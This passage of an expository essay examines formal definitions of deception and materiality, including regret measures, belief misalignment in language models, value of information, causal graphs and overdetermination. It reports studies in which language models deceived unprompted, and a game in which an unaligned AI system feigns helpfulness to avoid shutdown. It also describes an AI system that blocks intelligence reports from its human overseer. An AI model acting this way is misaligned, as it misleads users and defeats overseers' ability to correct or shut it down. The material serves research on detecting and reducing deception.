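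The comparison case can also use the same message with a different listener. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the agent who sees through the bluff receives the same message as the victim but reasons two levels deeper about the other player. This comparison is less suitable for judging an adviser, because a listener can detect that a message is misleading without learning the truth. A buyer who recognized message B as misleading and ignored it would return to 60% and still buy the laptop.

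### Regret compared with the prior

The prior is a practical comparison case, despite Sobel's objection, because a researcher does not have to work out what else the speaker could have said. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) uses it to define deception as a form of regret.

In their model, the listener updates a belief after each message and takes the action with the highest reward under that belief. The speaker's regret score is

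Regret = (listener's expected reward when acting on the prior) − (listener's expected reward when acting on the updated beliefs),

with both rewards added up over the whole interaction. A speaker with positive regret is deceptive, one with negative regret is altruistic, and one with zero regret is neutral. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts this rule.) On this measure, deception occurs when the listener would have been better off not interacting with the speaker at all.

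If the reward is the laptop buyer's expected payoff under the warranted belief, message B has a regret of 0 and is neutral. Message A and the honest message both have a regret of −40, so by this measure they are equally altruistic.

The reward can also be the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues call the version based on payoffs *task regret* and the version based on accuracy *belief regret*. To see which fits people's judgments better, they showed 50 users ten random interactions in each of three scenarios: a house sale, a nutritionist's consultation and small talk between colleagues. The users rated how deceptive each interaction was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated how well the ratings correlated with each kind of regret and with a combination of the two fitted by regression.

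| Correlation with human ratings | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined regret | GPT-4's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret did better than task regret in all three scenarios. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that both matter, because the combination did best. The evidence is weaker in the house sale, where adding task regret raised the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.70. A regression on two measures always fits its own data at least as well as a regression on one of them. The gains in the other two scenarios are larger, but even the combined measure accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the nutritionist ratings.

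The study leaves open whether a speaker is deceptive if the listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that affect their reward. The paper that introduced belief misalignment, by Abdulhai and colleagues in October 2025, gives an example. A seller falsely says that a small house with many bedrooms is big. The buyer, who wants many bedrooms, infers that the house probably has them, so the lie improves their belief about what matters most to them. A true statement can make that belief less accurate, as when a buyer hears that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms.

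### Belief misalignment in language models

In the 2025 paper, language models play a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity worker or a negotiator, and another model estimates what the listener believes about a set of facts. The score is

Belief misalignment = (error in the listener's beliefs at the end − error at the start) / number of the speaker's messages,

where the error is the sum of the distances between the listener's beliefs and the truth. The score is negative if the listener ends up better informed. In one example, an honest seller reduces a buyer's errors from two to none over three messages and scores about −0.67.

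Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues, 15 from each task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with the size of the change in belief in either direction, and 0.61 with the count of falsehoods. Counting falsehoods misses misleading answers that contain no lie. In another example, a support agent sells a laptop that is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When the customer asks about a touchscreen, the agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up wrong about three of the five facts, but the model that judged the dialogue found no deceptive statements.

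The paper gives this dialogue a misalignment of 0.6, the share of facts the customer has wrong at the end. That figure compares the customer with someone who knows the truth. The formula compares the customer's final beliefs with what they believed at the start, so it would give a score of zero if they had already been wrong about those three facts. The agent would then have maintained a false belief without creating it, as Vivendi did.

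Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded, from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The models behaved deceptively in about 26% of their turns without being instructed to deceive. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, raised the misalignment score of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house sale but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task. Because the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, a score above zero does not necessarily mean that the listener ended up worse informed.

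They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the house sale in several ways. The most effective was PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with low misalignment as the reward.

| Version of the model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

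PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues call the loss in task performance insignificant, though average task reward fell by about a quarter. Supervised training halved misalignment with almost no loss in task performance.

Measuring from the listener's prior belief matters less in training than in judging a single dialogue. The listener's initial error is fixed before the speaker says anything, so for a given number of messages, the speaker gets the lowest score by leaving the listener as well informed as possible. But in a single dialogue, an auditor who counts only scores above zero as deception would clear a speaker who leaves a false belief in place.

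### What the ratings can show about materiality

Only the 2024 study tested lost payoff, and in that study belief error tracked people's judgments of deception better than lost payoff did. The result fits Sobel's distinction between deception, which concerns beliefs, and damage, which concerns consequences. The users rated how deceptive each interaction was, not how much it mattered to the listener, so their ratings are poor evidence against using lost payoff to measure materiality. But the ratings suggest that a ban limited to material false impressions would permit some conduct that users consider deceptive.

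The choice of comparison case may also have weakened task regret. Task regret measured from the prior is zero for any message that leaves the listener's action unchanged, including one that keeps a buyer from backing out of a bad purchase. People who rate such a message may compare it with what an honest seller would have said. Neither study calculated lost payoff against an honest seller's message, so it is unknown how closely the expected loss of 40 from message B would match people's judgments of how deceptive the message is or how much it matters.

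## Value of information and facts that cannot matter to a decision

Expected loss puts a price on a false impression. Decision theorists have long had a price for a fact, the *value of information*, which is the rise in the best attainable expected utility when a person can observe the fact before deciding. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, credit the definition to a 1966 paper by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. They write it as a difference:

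Value of information = (highest expected utility with the observation) − (highest expected utility without it).

With a warranted belief of 30% that the battery is good, the laptop buyer skips the purchase and gets 0. If they could learn the battery's state first, they would buy in the 30% of cases where it is good, gaining 100, and skip in the rest. Their average payoff would be 30, so learning the state is worth 30. Shachter's *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) calls this quantity the "value of clairvoyance". No real battery test can be worth more, because a test can at best reveal the state.

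The value of the information depends on the user's prior, *p*. For this user, it is 100 times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is 40 at the prior of 60%. The value is highest, at 50, when *p* is 50% and buying and skipping are equally good, and it is zero when the user is already certain either way.

Information that cannot change the user's action is worth nothing. Suppose a user is 90% confident in the battery, and a report is equally likely to raise that to 100% or lower it to 80%. The user buys either way. Buying looks worth +100 after a good report and +60 after a bad one, which averages to +80, the same as before the report. This holds generally because the beliefs a user might reach average to the belief they started with, so the expected utility of any fixed action also averages to its starting value. The user might still read such a report with interest, and under *TSC* it could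 be material because of its weight in their deliberations. Value of information fits the other legal reading, in which a fact matters because it changes what someone does.

### Omissions and corrections

Suppose the assistant's evidence is a technician's report that the user has not seen. Half of such reports are favorable and indicate a 90% chance that the battery is good. The other half are unfavorable and indicate a 30% chance. These figures average to 60%, the user's prior.

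Without the report, the user buys and expects +20. With it, they buy if it is favorable, which is worth +80, and skip if it is unfavorable, which is worth 0. These outcomes average 40, so the report is worth 40 − 20 = 20.

The same figure comes from the losses that silence causes. If the assistant withholds a favorable report, the user buys anyway and loses nothing. If it withholds an unfavorable one, the user buys when they should have skipped and has an expected loss of 40. The average is again 20. For any report,

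Value of information = Σ (probability of each result) × (expected loss from acting without that result).

The materiality of an omission is therefore the value of the omitted fact, provided that the user keeps their prior beliefs when the assistant says nothing. A developer deciding whether assistants may withhold technicians' reports would use the average value, 20. An auditor who knows that a particular assistant withheld an unfavorable report would use 40.

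For false statements, expected loss similarly measures the value of correcting the user before they choose. After message B, the correction is worth 40, because it leads the user to skip the laptop instead of buying it. A user who already held the warranted belief would learn nothing from the correction.

This differs from the value of learning the battery's true state, and one can rise while the other falls. The table is based on the assumption that a false message persuades the original user to buy.

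| Warranted belief that the battery is good | Value of learning the true state, at the warranted belief | Expected loss from the false message |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 30% | 30 | 40 |
| 10% | 10 | 80 |
| 0% | 0 | 100 |

If the assistant is certain that the battery is worn, a user who has been told so would gain nothing from a further test, but this is also when lying about the battery does the most damage. A specification that measured the materiality of a false statement by the value of learning the fact it concerns, calculated from the belief the evidence warrants, would therefore treat the most harmful lies as immaterial.

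### Information that makes things worse

A user who interprets a signal correctly cannot be worse off on average for having it, since they could always ignore it. But an honest signal can still mislead in a single case. In 15% of all cases, the battery is good but the technician's report is unfavorable, which costs the user 100 by leading them to pass up a good purchase. In 35% of cases, the battery is worn and the unfavorable report saves them 100. Averaged over all cases, the report saves 35 and costs 15, so it is worth 20.

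*Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* (Braghieri, 2023) separates this average from the value of a signal in each state of the world. On average, the report is worth −25 if the battery is good and +87.5 if it is worn. Passing on an unfavorable report about a good battery creates no false impression, so judging the assistant by how the purchase turned out would penalize it for honesty in 15% of conversations.

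The average itself can become negative if the user misreads the signal. In Braghieri's example, a driver chooses between two gates of a German parking garage, marked *Einfahrt* (entrance) and *Ausfahrt* (exit). Choosing the entrance is worth 1 and choosing the exit 0. The entrance is on the right in 80% of garages, but the driver is British and thinks it is on the right in only 20%.

Without signs, the British driver heads left and chooses the correct gate 20% of the time. If they understand German, the signs raise that to 100%, a gain of 0.8. A driver with accurate expectations would gain only 0.2, because they would choose correctly 80% of the time without signs. If the British driver thinks *Ausfahrt* means entrance, they always choose the wrong gate, and the signs have a value of −0.2.

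Braghieri proves that the value of a signal to any such user is

value to a user who makes no mistakes + expected loss from the user's mistaken prior − average expected loss from beliefs after the signal.

For the driver who understands German, this is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.8. For the driver who confuses the words, it is 0.2 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.2. In each sum, the last two terms are the expected loss from the laptop example, before and after the signal.

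Reading too much into a signal is riskier than reading too little into it. A user who would lose only 25 from a worn battery should buy whenever the chance of a good one is above 20%. After an unfavorable report the chance is 30%, so buying is still worth 12.5 on average. A user who overreacts and takes the report to mean 10% skips the purchase and loses that 12.5, while one who underreacts and takes it to mean 40% buys and loses nothing. With two states and two possible signals, users never lose on average from seeing the signals, in any decision, if they know which state each signal favors and their beliefs stay within the range the signals support. Braghieri shows that if their beliefs fall outside that range, seeing the signals always makes them worse off on average in at least one possible decision.

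In the same framework, Braghieri defines deception as sending a message that the sender correctly expects to make the true state seem less likely than it did under the prior. Under assumptions that include an accurate prior and correct use of probability, every deceptive message makes communication worse than silence in at least one possible decision, though it may still help in others. With only two states and two messages, it does not help in any decision. A message that is immaterial to one user's purchase can therefore be material to someone with different options or values.

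### When a little information is worth nothing

Suppose a battery test is right with probability *c*, whether the battery is good or worn. If the user starts at the warranted belief of 30%, a "good" result from a test that is right 60% of the time raises it to only about 39%, so they still skip. The test is worth nothing until *c* exceeds 70%. Above that, it is worth 100*c* − 70, which is 10 for a test that is right 80% of the time and 30 for a perfect one.

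Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem for a signal whose informativeness depends on a number θ, with θ = 0 meaning no information. The marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero if there are finitely many states and signal results, the probability of each result changes smoothly as θ rises from zero, and some optimal way of responding to the signal approaches a single fixed action as θ shrinks to zero. If the information is worth something at a higher θ, its value must therefore rise at an increasing rate over some range, contrary to the usual economic pattern of diminishing returns.

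The conditions can fail in ordinary cases. At a belief of exactly 50%, the laptop buyer is indifferent, so even a test that is right 51% of the time changes what they do and is worth 1. The conditions also fail for a test that certifies a small share θ of good batteries and never certifies a worn one. Usually there is no certificate, which reveals almost nothing, but a certificate proves that the battery is good. At a warranted belief of 30%, the test is worth 30θ, which is positive however small θ is.

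The result therefore depends on how one measures the amount of information, as Whitmeyer (2024) emphasizes in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. Whitmeyer measures it by how far the signal is expected to move beliefs. Even a tiny amount then has positive marginal value if someone chooses the most useful signal of a given size, but it is worthless at almost every prior if they choose the least useful one. A speaker who wants to appear informative without affecting the decision would choose the least useful signal.

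Facts that are worthless individually can also be valuable together. Consider a user whose belief starts at 30% and three independent tests that are each right 60% of the time. One or two of the tests are worth nothing to this user, because even two "good" results raise the belief only to about 49%, which is not enough to make the user buy. Three "good" results raise it to about 59%, and the user buys, so the three tests together are worth 2. An assistant that withheld all three could truthfully report that each was immaterial on its own. A materiality test for omissions therefore has to consider all the assistant's omissions together.

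All of these calculations use the user's utilities, which an assistant may not know. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition for zero marginal value that depends only on the signal, whatever the decision-maker wants. Researchers working with causal graphs have looked for similar conditions that rule out any value at all.

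### Material facts in a causal graph

An *influence diagram* is a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities. Its arrows show causation and what the decision-maker knows at each decision. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) calls an observation *material* to a decision if its value of information is greater than zero.

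The first example is a coin toss. The decision-maker calls heads or tails and receives 1 for a correct call and 0 otherwise. Someone who sees the result before calling always gets 1, while someone who doesn't gets 0.5 on average. The value of information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the result is material.

The graph for this game has arrows from the coin to the call, from the call to the reward, and from the coin to the reward. If we remove the last arrow, the coin can affect the reward only through the call. Once the decision-maker has chosen a call, the coin gives no further information about the reward. Some optimal strategy then ignores the coin, whatever the probabilities and rewards are, so we can prove from the graph alone that the coin is immaterial.

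For a single decision, an observation can be material only if it passes two checks. The decision must affect the outcome, directly or through other variables. And the observation must still be able to carry information about the outcome once we take the decision and all the other observations as known. The second check uses a procedure called *d-separation*, which traces every path between the observation and the outcome, in either direction along the arrows, and looks for a variable that blocks it:

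- A variable in the middle of a chain of causes, or a common cause of its two neighbors on the path, blocks the path if its value is known.
- A variable that is a common effect of its two neighbors blocks the path unless its value, or that of something it influences, is known.

If every path has a block, the observation is immaterial.

In the laptop example, suppose a seller's summary is based only on the technician's report. The summary can matter to a user who has not read the report, but it is immaterial to one who has, because the known report blocks the path from the battery to the summary.

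The rule for common effects is less intuitive. Suppose a shop discounts only laptops that have a worn battery or a scratched case, and the user does not care about scratches. The condition of the case alone gives no information about the battery, but if the user knows that the laptop is discounted, an unscratched case implies a worn battery. A specification that classed scratches as immaterial because they are cosmetic would therefore be wrong in this case.

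Carey and colleagues describe an extreme version that earlier researchers used to prove that the test is *complete*. This means that for any observation that passes both checks, some decision problem with the same graph makes it material. The decision-maker has to guess a hidden random bit, 0 or 1. They can see another random bit and a signal that shows whether the two bits differ. Neither observation helps on its own, but together they reveal the hidden bit. Each is therefore worth 0.5 to someone who has the other, and otherwise nothing.

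### Several decisions

When there is more than one decision, a fact can carry information about the outcome and still be immaterial to an early choice, because the decision-maker can use it later. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt extended the graphical test to such cases. Their procedure removes the arrow from an observation to a decision if the observation carries no further information about any outcome that the decision can influence. Removing one arrow can make another removable, so the procedure repeats until it can remove no more. They proved that an observation can be material exactly when its arrow remains.

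The proof applies to *soluble* graphs, in which one can always find the best rule for a decision without knowing what rules the earlier decisions followed. A graph is soluble if the decision-maker remembers all their previous observations and choices. The proof does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. For example, if two choices jointly determine an outcome and nothing else is uncertain, the arrow from the first choice to the second remains, but the decision-maker can fix both choices in advance and doesn't need to remember the first.

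Insoluble graphs represent decision-makers who forget something relevant. In one example from Carey and colleagues, a person sees a coin and takes an action, then forgets the coin and has to name the side it landed on. If they can still see their earlier action, they can always be right by taking one action for heads and another for tails. Otherwise they are right half the time. The past action is therefore material, although no earlier graphical test could determine whether such an action could be material.

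For these graphs, a criterion that Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020 identifies some immaterial observations, but nobody has shown whether it identifies all of them. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary. If no observation in a graph meets that condition, and every decision and observation passes the single-decision checks, then any of the observations can be material. It is not known whether the remaining conditions are necessary. One obstacle to settling this is that a strategy can encode a fact in two other decisions, neither of which reveals it alone, so that a later decision recovers the fact without observing it.

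An assistant advising someone on a single purchase needs only the single-decision test. The open cases could arise when a user returns after forgetting part of an earlier conversation.

### What a graph can certify

The graphical test suits a specification because it does not require a utility function. If a fact is immaterial under the test, it is immaterial for every set of probabilities and utilities compatible with the graph. A false impression about that fact cannot lead a user who reasons with the same graph to a worse choice, whatever they would pay for a good battery.

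The graph still has to record what the user cares about, though not how much. If nothing connects the color of the carton to the user's utility, the test will certify the color as immaterial, which is wrong if the user is buying the laptop as a gift and wants it to look nice. A missing causal arrow can therefore make the test certify a material fact as immaterial. An unnecessary arrow can only prevent the test from certifying a fact that is immaterial, so a cautious developer would include every arrow that might exist. But with enough arrows, the test can't certify any fact as immaterial.

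For arrows that show what the user knows, neither adding nor omitting a doubtful arrow is the safe choice, because either error can make the test wrongly certify a fact as immaterial. If the graph wrongly shows that the user has read the technician's report, the test certifies the seller's summary as immaterial. If the graph leaves out the user's knowledge of the shop's discount, the test certifies the scratches as immaterial.

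When the test does not rule a fact out, it does not measure how much the fact matters. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) provides a measure that does not require knowing the payoffs. It is the largest factor by which additional information could multiply a decision-maker's expected payoff, over all possible nonnegative payoffs. For a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one, the factor for a perfect inspection is 2, so the inspection can at most double the expected payoff. If the factor were close to 1, the information would hardly matter to anyone.

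The laptop buyer's payoffs include losses, so a constant must be added to all of them before this measure applies. Adding 100 makes skipping worth 100 and buying worth 200 or 0. At the warranted belief, learning the battery's state then raises the expected payoff from 100 to 130, a factor of 1.3. Adding 1,000 instead would give a factor of 1.03 for the same decision, so a threshold on this ratio would depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. The measure is also hard to compute. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether the value of perfect information reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem. The problem becomes manageable if there are only a few situations that the decision-maker cannot tell apart at any one time.

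Most published uses of graphical materiality concern an AI system's own decisions. Carey and colleagues note, for example, that if a human overseer's corrective instruction can reach a system's decisions only through immaterial observations, some optimal strategies do not depend on it. To judge a false impression, the analyst has to apply the test to the user's decision. Even then, the test shows only whether a fact could matter to that decision, not whether a false statement about it did. The state of the battery is material to the laptop buyer, but message A, which misleads them about it, causes no loss.

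The reverse can happen if the user reasons with the wrong graph. Suppose a user mistakenly believes that refurbished laptops in white cartons always have new batteries. The carton's color has no real connection to the battery, so the test classifies it as immaterial. But if the assistant falsely says the carton is white, this user buys the laptop and has an expected loss of 40. To catch that falsehood, an auditor needs to know which connections the user believes in as well as which exist.

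## Causal models of a false impression's influence on a choice

A false impression affected a user's choice if the user would have acted differently had they observed the truth, with everything else held fixed. This test is counterfactual because it concerns a situation that did not occur. An analyst can apply it with a causal model, which gives each variable a rule that determines its value from the values of its causes. The analyst changes one variable or rule, keeps the rest, and calculates the result.

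### Incentives to influence, signal and deceive

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) uses this method to define an incentive to deceive. Its influence diagrams contain several decision-makers, each with their own decisions and utilities, but no variable for what anyone believes. The definitions refer only to behavior because people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions.

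The main example is a shutdown game. An AI system is either aligned with human preferences or unaligned, each with probability 1/2. The system knows its type, but the human does not. The system chooses whether to help humans, and the human sees this choice before deciding whether to shut the system down. The human gets +1 for leaving an aligned system on or shutting an unaligned one down, and −1 otherwise. The system gets +10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down. An aligned system also gets +1 for helping and −1 for refusing, and these two payoffs are reversed for an unaligned system.

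If the human shuts down only systems that refuse to help, an unaligned system gets 1 − 10 = −9 for honestly refusing and −1 + 10 = 9 for helping. Both types therefore help, and the human never shuts the system down. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

| System's type | Human's action at equilibrium | Human's payoff | Human's action after observing the type | Human's payoff |
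|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Leave on | +1 | Leave on | +1 |
| Unaligned | Leave on | −1 | Shut down | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | | +1 |

Observing the system's type would change the human's choice half the time and raise their expected utility from 0 to 1, so the value of information is 1. Because both types help, the human learns nothing from seeing the system help. The equilibrium depends on a tie between leaving every system on and shutting every system down, which are both worth 0. If aligned systems were even slightly rarer, leaving them all on would no longer be the human's best response.

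Ward and colleagues define three incentives, each of which builds on the one before:

- A system has an incentive to *influence* a decision if it could have followed some worse policy for itself under which the other player, responding optimally, would have decided differently.
- It has an incentive to *signal* a fact if it has an incentive to influence the decision, but would have none if the analyst added an arrow to the diagram that let the other player observe the fact.
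- It has an incentive to *deceive* the other player about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it, and the other player's decision differs from the one they would make with the added arrow while the system's policy stays the same.

The system in the shutdown game meets all three definitions. If it had helped only when aligned, the human would have shut it down half the time, so it has an incentive to influence the human. A human who could see the system's type would ignore whether it helps, so the influence works only by hiding the type. That human would also shut down unaligned systems, whereas the human at equilibrium never shuts them down.

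The last definition contains a materiality condition, which requires that the other player choose differently than they would have if they had observed the truth. The condition does not depend on how much that player loses.

### Observing the fact or the speaker's evidence

The added arrow lets the user observe the fact itself, which the speaker may not know. Suppose an assistant wants exactly what the laptop buyer wants and honestly passes on the technician's report, which the buyer follows. A buyer who could see the battery's condition would choose differently in 20% of cases: the 5% in which the report is favorable but the battery is worn, and the 15% in which the report is unfavorable but the battery is good. That buyer would also not need the report. Under the 2022 definition, this honest assistant therefore has an incentive to deceive the buyer about the battery.

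If the arrow starts at the report instead of the battery, the user makes the same choice with or without the arrow, and the incentive to deceive disappears. The report is the right starting point in a specification for judging speakers by their evidence.

Ward and colleagues chose the broader definition deliberately, arguing that a high standard suits safety-critical systems and that a system judged only by its own beliefs could pass the test by manipulating them. Their definition also covers a system that hides information it has never seen. In one example, an AI system in a nuclear command can block an intelligence report it has not read. Its goal is to prevent any launch, while the human wants to launch only if an attack is coming. The system blocks the report if the human already thinks an attack is unlikely, since the report could then only make a launch more likely, and lets it through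 if the human thinks an attack is likely.

### When truthfulness is best for the user

In the 2022 paper, a policy is truthful about a fact if the other player, responding optimally, acts as they would after observing it. Ward and colleagues prove that with two players, a truthful policy gives the other player the highest expected utility they can get. The proof requires that the speaker affect the other player's utility only through that player's decision, and that observing the fact have no value in itself. (The paper writes the first condition as a statistical independence, but it has to be causal. An honest system's choice to help is correlated with the human's payoff in the shutdown game, because both depend on the system's type.)

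The theorem also requires that the speaker have nothing else useful to convey. Its proof compares each policy only with the same policy plus an observation of the fact, so it does not show that a truthful policy beats every other policy. For example, if an assistant has room for one sentence, truthfully reporting a loose hinge may help the user less than reporting a failing motherboard. The mushroom guide could mention only one feature and so does not meet this condition, which is why the guide's helpful lie does not contradict the theorem.

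### Definitions of belief, intention and deception

An account of deception should not apply to the honest assistant with an imperfect report. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, excluded such cases by adding conditions on belief and intention. They developed the definitions with Tom Everitt in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate them as follows:

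- An agent *believes* a proposition if they act as though they had observed that it is true, and would have acted differently had they observed that it is false.
- An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if that outcome was the reason for their choice of policy. If the outcome had been guaranteed anyway, they would not have minded choosing another policy.
- One agent *deceives* another about a proposition if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second believes the proposition and it is false, and the first does not believe it.

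Both papers illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. An attacker sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if it retreats, so no attack happens.

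When the defender is weak, the attacker acts as though the defender were strong but would attack if they knew the truth, so the attacker has a false belief. The defender intends to prevent the attack, since a weak defender would retreat and get 3 instead of 2 if the attacker were certain to stay away. The defender defends whatever its type, so its behavior does not show that it believes it is strong. All the conditions for deception hold, even though the attacker correctly puts the chance of a strong defender at 90%.

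The definition of belief therefore requires behavior to respond to the proposition. A user who believes something false in this sense would have chosen differently had they observed the truth. Someone who would buy a laptop whatever the state of its battery has no belief about the battery under this definition, so a lie about it cannot deceive them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adopts the definitions and describes a belief that does not affect behavior as "unidentifiable" from behavior. A specification that used this account of deception would thus include an implicit materiality condition, which would exclude false impressions that change no action.

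The definition also turns degrees of belief into all-or-nothing beliefs. The user who is 45% confident that the battery is good after message A skips the laptop, so they count as believing it is worn. At 55%, after message B, they count as believing it is good. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this is less precise than a continuous measure, and that behavior may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions.

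An impression is "false" here if it doesn't match the facts. So if the battery is good, message B deceives nobody under the definition, whatever the assistant's evidence supported.

Two examples show what the added conditions exclude. A submarine honestly sends another the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine steers the wrong way. The sender wanted to influence the other's course but did not intend this error. In the second example, a tennis umpire whose view is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to accept the call but also believes it, so the call is a mistake, not deception.

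### Training agents not to deceive

Because the definition refers only to behavior, a program can check whether a policy meets it. Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of training an agent not to deceive. One cuts the causal path from the agent's action to the other player's decision during training, so that the agent cannot learn to influence that decision. The other, called *shielding*, checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects any that deceive.

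Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game, while an agent trained without them learned to bluff. In a second game, the agent reported a number from 0 to 2 that the other player had to guess. The agent gained from correct guesses, but in 10% of rounds it could gain more from a particular wrong guess. Without either method, it learned to deceive. With shielding, it always told the truth. With the path cut, it learned nothing, because in this game it could gain only by influencing the other player.

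The tests are very small. Each game has one round, and the other player never adapts. The program checks every possible situation, which may be impractical in a larger problem. The check also uses the behavioral definition of belief, so it would accept a false message that did not change the other player's decision.

### How later research treats the definition

Recent definitions often keep the effect on behavior and drop intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites Ward and colleagues for a working definition of deception as a misrepresentation that can cause some behavior in the recipient. It leaves out intent because researchers disagree about whether language models have any. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires the receiver to take an action that is rational given their belief and that benefits, or could benefit,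 the signaler. The receiver's belief must differ from the signaler's, but it may turn out to be true. This definition handles message B better than the 2023 definition, but it requires a benefit to the signaler, which materiality does not.

Other researchers define deception by what the speaker attempts. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. It adapts a definition of human deception that includes the phrase "whether successful or not". A lie about the battery to someone who would buy the laptop anyway is deception by this definition, though not by Ward's.

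Starace and colleagues use the 2023 definition partly because it does not require a false statement. They report that in 95.8% of cases, a deceptive game character misled players with true statements and selective framing, which a fact-checker would miss.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, criticizes a purely behavioral definition by Park and colleagues, arguing that behavior alone cannot establish deceit. A system could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and then deny it a quarter of the time, but nothing in the system would select the denial for its effect on anyone. Ward's intention condition would exclude this system, since the coin flips do not depend on what the user will do. For language models, Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a model favors a falsehood only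 when it gains by misleading, for example by denying a trade it made but not confessing to one it didn't make.

The condition that the speaker not believe the proposition is also hard to check. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior, and describes problems in applying even this standard to language models. A materiality test can avoid part of this difficulty by judging the message against the evidence the assistant had, which an auditor can often examine directly.

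### Two lies that would each have sufficed

Suppose the assistant's evidence still supports a 30% chance that the battery is good, but it tells the laptop buyer that the shop has just replaced the battery and that the battery passed a capacity test. Both claims are false. Each multiplies the user's odds of a good battery by 4, so either alone would raise their belief to 63%, and together they raise it to 87%. The user buys the laptop, and would also have bought it after hearing only one of the lies. Under a test that removes one statement at a time, each lie is therefore immaterial, although together they leave the user 40 worse off.

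The 2023 definition of belief has the same problem. If the user learned that the shop had not replaced the battery, but still trusted the assistant about the test, they would buy the laptop anyway. Under the definition, they therefore do not believe that the shop replaced the battery or, for the same reason, that the battery passed the test. They do count as believing that at least one of the claims is true, since they would not buy the laptop if they knew both were false. An auditor can detect the deception only by asking about that combined proposition or about the battery itself.

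Comparing the user's choice with the one they would make after an honest and complete message also works, because it removes both lies at once. But it does not identify which statements are responsible, and a system that checks each sentence before sending it needs that information.

Researchers who study *actual causation*, or whether one particular event caused another, call this pattern *overdetermination*. They start from the "but-for" test used in law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who visits sunny Rome and also goes to a tanning salon. She would still have a tan if she had skipped either one, yet the paper counts both as causes.

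Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started alone. Two earlier definitions by Halpern and Judea Pearl count the lightning as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the arsonist had not dropped the match. They count the match as a cause for the same reason. The modified definition lets an analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, and the arsonist did drop the match. Preventing the fire therefore requires removing both the match and the lightning, so the two together are the cause and each is part of it.

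The two lies told to the laptop buyer are likewise a joint cause of the purchase. The definition also excludes anything superfluous from a cause, such as an additional lie about the color of the carton.

Whether each lie counts as a cause or only as part of one can depend on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern adds variables that record whether the fire started from the match alone, from the lightning alone or from both. For the laptop, these would record whether the user relied on the first lie alone, on the second alone or on both. The user did not rely on either lie alone, so the analyst may hold those two variables at "no". Removing either lie then prevents the purchase, which makes each lie a cause by itself. Halpern considers this a feature, since an analyst who includes such variables presumably cares how the result came about. But if the analyst instead uses a single variable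 for the user's confidence, at 30%, 63% or 87%, each lie is again only part of a cause.

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the effect. Each lie suffices for the purchase when combined with the user's initial belief and preferences, which would not suffice alone. Beckers formalizes this idea in twelve ways and shows that one is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition. Beckers also reports that Halpern later suggested treating any part of a cause as a cause.

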